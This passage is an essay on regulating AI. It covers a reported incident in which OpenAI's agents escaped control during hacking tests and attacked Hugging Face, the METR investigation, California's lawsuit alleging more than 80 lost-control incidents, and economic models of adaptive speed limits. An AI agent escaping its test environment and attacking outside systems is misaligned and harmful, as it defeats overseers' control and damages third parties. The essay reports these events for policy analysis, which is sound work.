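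Outsiders' knowledge of what happened comes from an investigation that OpenAI allowed. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. To review more than a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. METR acknowledged that it had weighed the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. According to The Decoder, it has since called for independent investigations of the causes of such incidents, which would take weeks or months and need deep access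 to the company.

#### Does existing law cover it?

Supporters of use rules can reply that hacking and negligence are illegal both before and after a product's release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is testing that argument. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco under two old laws that do not mention AI. One prohibits unfair business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, or interference with rights that a whole community shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately tests models without the safeguards it puts in its public ones, and that it missed signs that agents had already escaped.

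OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the suit appears to single OpenAI out (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. An industry-wide problem may explain why OpenAI faced the risk, but it doesn't settle whether the company took enough care.

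Florida had already used existing law against OpenAI in June, when its attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the way they marketed ChatGPT and allegedly hid its dangers. That suit concerns a product in public use, whereas Bonta's concerns tests that were never meant to involve the public. If California wins, developers will have reason to take care during testing even without an AI statute.

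The suit also shows how much that approach depends on luck and timing. Bonta acted four months after the attack, and only after a victim had noticed it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI organisations in the suit would owe $400,000 in total, but other ways of counting could produce a far larger sum. The order Bonta wants, which would force OpenAI to change its practices, would probably matter more than the money.

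A government could also allow developers to run hacking evaluations only on computers with no internet connection, and require them to report any escape within a day. This would be a use rule because it would limit where and how people run the models while leaving the models legal, although the draft Great American AI Act would have counted it as a rule on development. An inspector could check the wiring and the logs without judging how capable the model was. The rule would cover this kind of accident, but it wouldn't stop a developer from building the model or a thief from stealing it.

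### A limit that rises with knowledge

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) works out when a government should limit how fast a technology grows. People learn about a new technology both by expanding it and seeing what happens, and by waiting. Expansion is risky if nobody can reverse it, and waiting delays the benefits.

In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. A firm decides each period how far to expand, and the regulator can set any rule or tax. The firm's payoff is an increasing, convex function of society's payoff, so gains from expansion affect the firm more strongly than losses to society do.

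Suppose that for each unit of expansion, society gains 1 if the technology is beneficial and loses 6 if it is harmful, while the firm gains 1 or loses only 1. With a 20% chance of harm, society can expect to lose 0.4 per unit (0.8 − 1.2), but the firm can expect to gain 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2), so it wants to expand at once. If a year of testing cuts the chance of harm to 5%, society can expect to gain 0.65 per unit, and the regulator should let the firm expand.

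Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further. Below that cap, the firm pays nothing and can do as it likes. The cap rises as reassuring evidence comes in and stays where it is if the evidence is bad.

The first of their two results is that no other rule or tax gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the firm knows or wants. This is because a firm that is keener on risk than society goes slower than the cap allows only when that also benefits society, so the regulator only needs to stop it from going too fast. If the firm in the example privately discovers that the chance of harm is 60%, its own expected result becomes a loss of 0.2 and it holds back. Society would want this too, because its expected loss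 is 3.2.

The second result is that, among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one a regulator would never later want to replace. A regulator that had promised another policy might regret it once the firm had expanded, and firms that expected the regulator to change its mind would plan accordingly.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that there is only one firm, that it knows at least as much as the regulator, that its expansion is irreversible, and that the regulator can see how far it has gone and stop it at the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should decide and how anyone would enforce them. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they also thought that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

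The cap can apply to deployment as well as development, so it can be a use rule. California's permits for driverless cars come close to this, since they allow a company more roads and higher speeds as it produces evidence. The main argument for caution is that expansion cannot be reversed, so the model gives less support to a cap on a hosted chatbot, which the provider can withdraw. That argument is much stronger for open weights, but releasing them makes a model available to anyone at once, which leaves no room to raise a limit gradually. A cap would therefore have to restrict which models a developer may publish. For dangers that arise during testing, it would have to limit development itself.

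Competition makes a cap harder to maintain than the mathematics implies. Anthropic in effect set its own cap on Claude Mythos Preview by giving access first to trusted defenders. Zhipu AI had no such cap, and within months Anthropic's restriction no longer kept the ability scarce.

### Whether a limit on something so valuable can last

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, doubt that governments could hold AI back for long, and judge it unlikely that regulation would prevent economic growth of more than 30% a year. They argue that if AI could do most human work, a country that restricted it would give up enormous wealth and perhaps military power, so governments would be tempted to relax their rules and companies to evade them. They expect controls on AI to be more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, than like the strict regulation of nuclear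 power stations.

One historical example is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. The government banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s until Parliament repealed the bans in the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally. The bans did little to slow the spread of industry.

They add that restrictions on training get harder to enforce as developers need less computing power for the same result. They cite estimates that the requirement halves every 9 to 16 months. The state laws on frontier models set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A model that needs that many today would need about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years at the faster rate, or about 2 × 10²⁵ at the slower one. Either way, a model with the same ability would fall below a fixed threshold, and enforcement would require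 watching many more people.

This is a strong argument against expecting any limit on AI's general abilities to last for decades, but it applies less to narrow use rules. England was protecting a commercial advantage, and the foreigners who bought the smuggled machines lost nothing by buying them. A hospital that must have a doctor check an AI's diagnosis gives up some savings but avoids harm to its patients and lawsuits from them. Erdil and Besiroglu list bans on unsupervised AI in hospitals and courtrooms among the ways governments could slow AI's economic effects, so such rules would also come under pressure if the savings from dropping them grew large enough.

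A limit that fails after five years can still be worthwhile, because it prevents five years of harm and may give people time to prepare. When Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to let a harmful technology become safe as people develop protections, the adaptive speed limit remains the best rule. Nuclear arms control is an encouraging comparison, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eight decades. But it has relied on inspectors who can track uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and difficult to make, whereas anyone can copy a published model almost for free.
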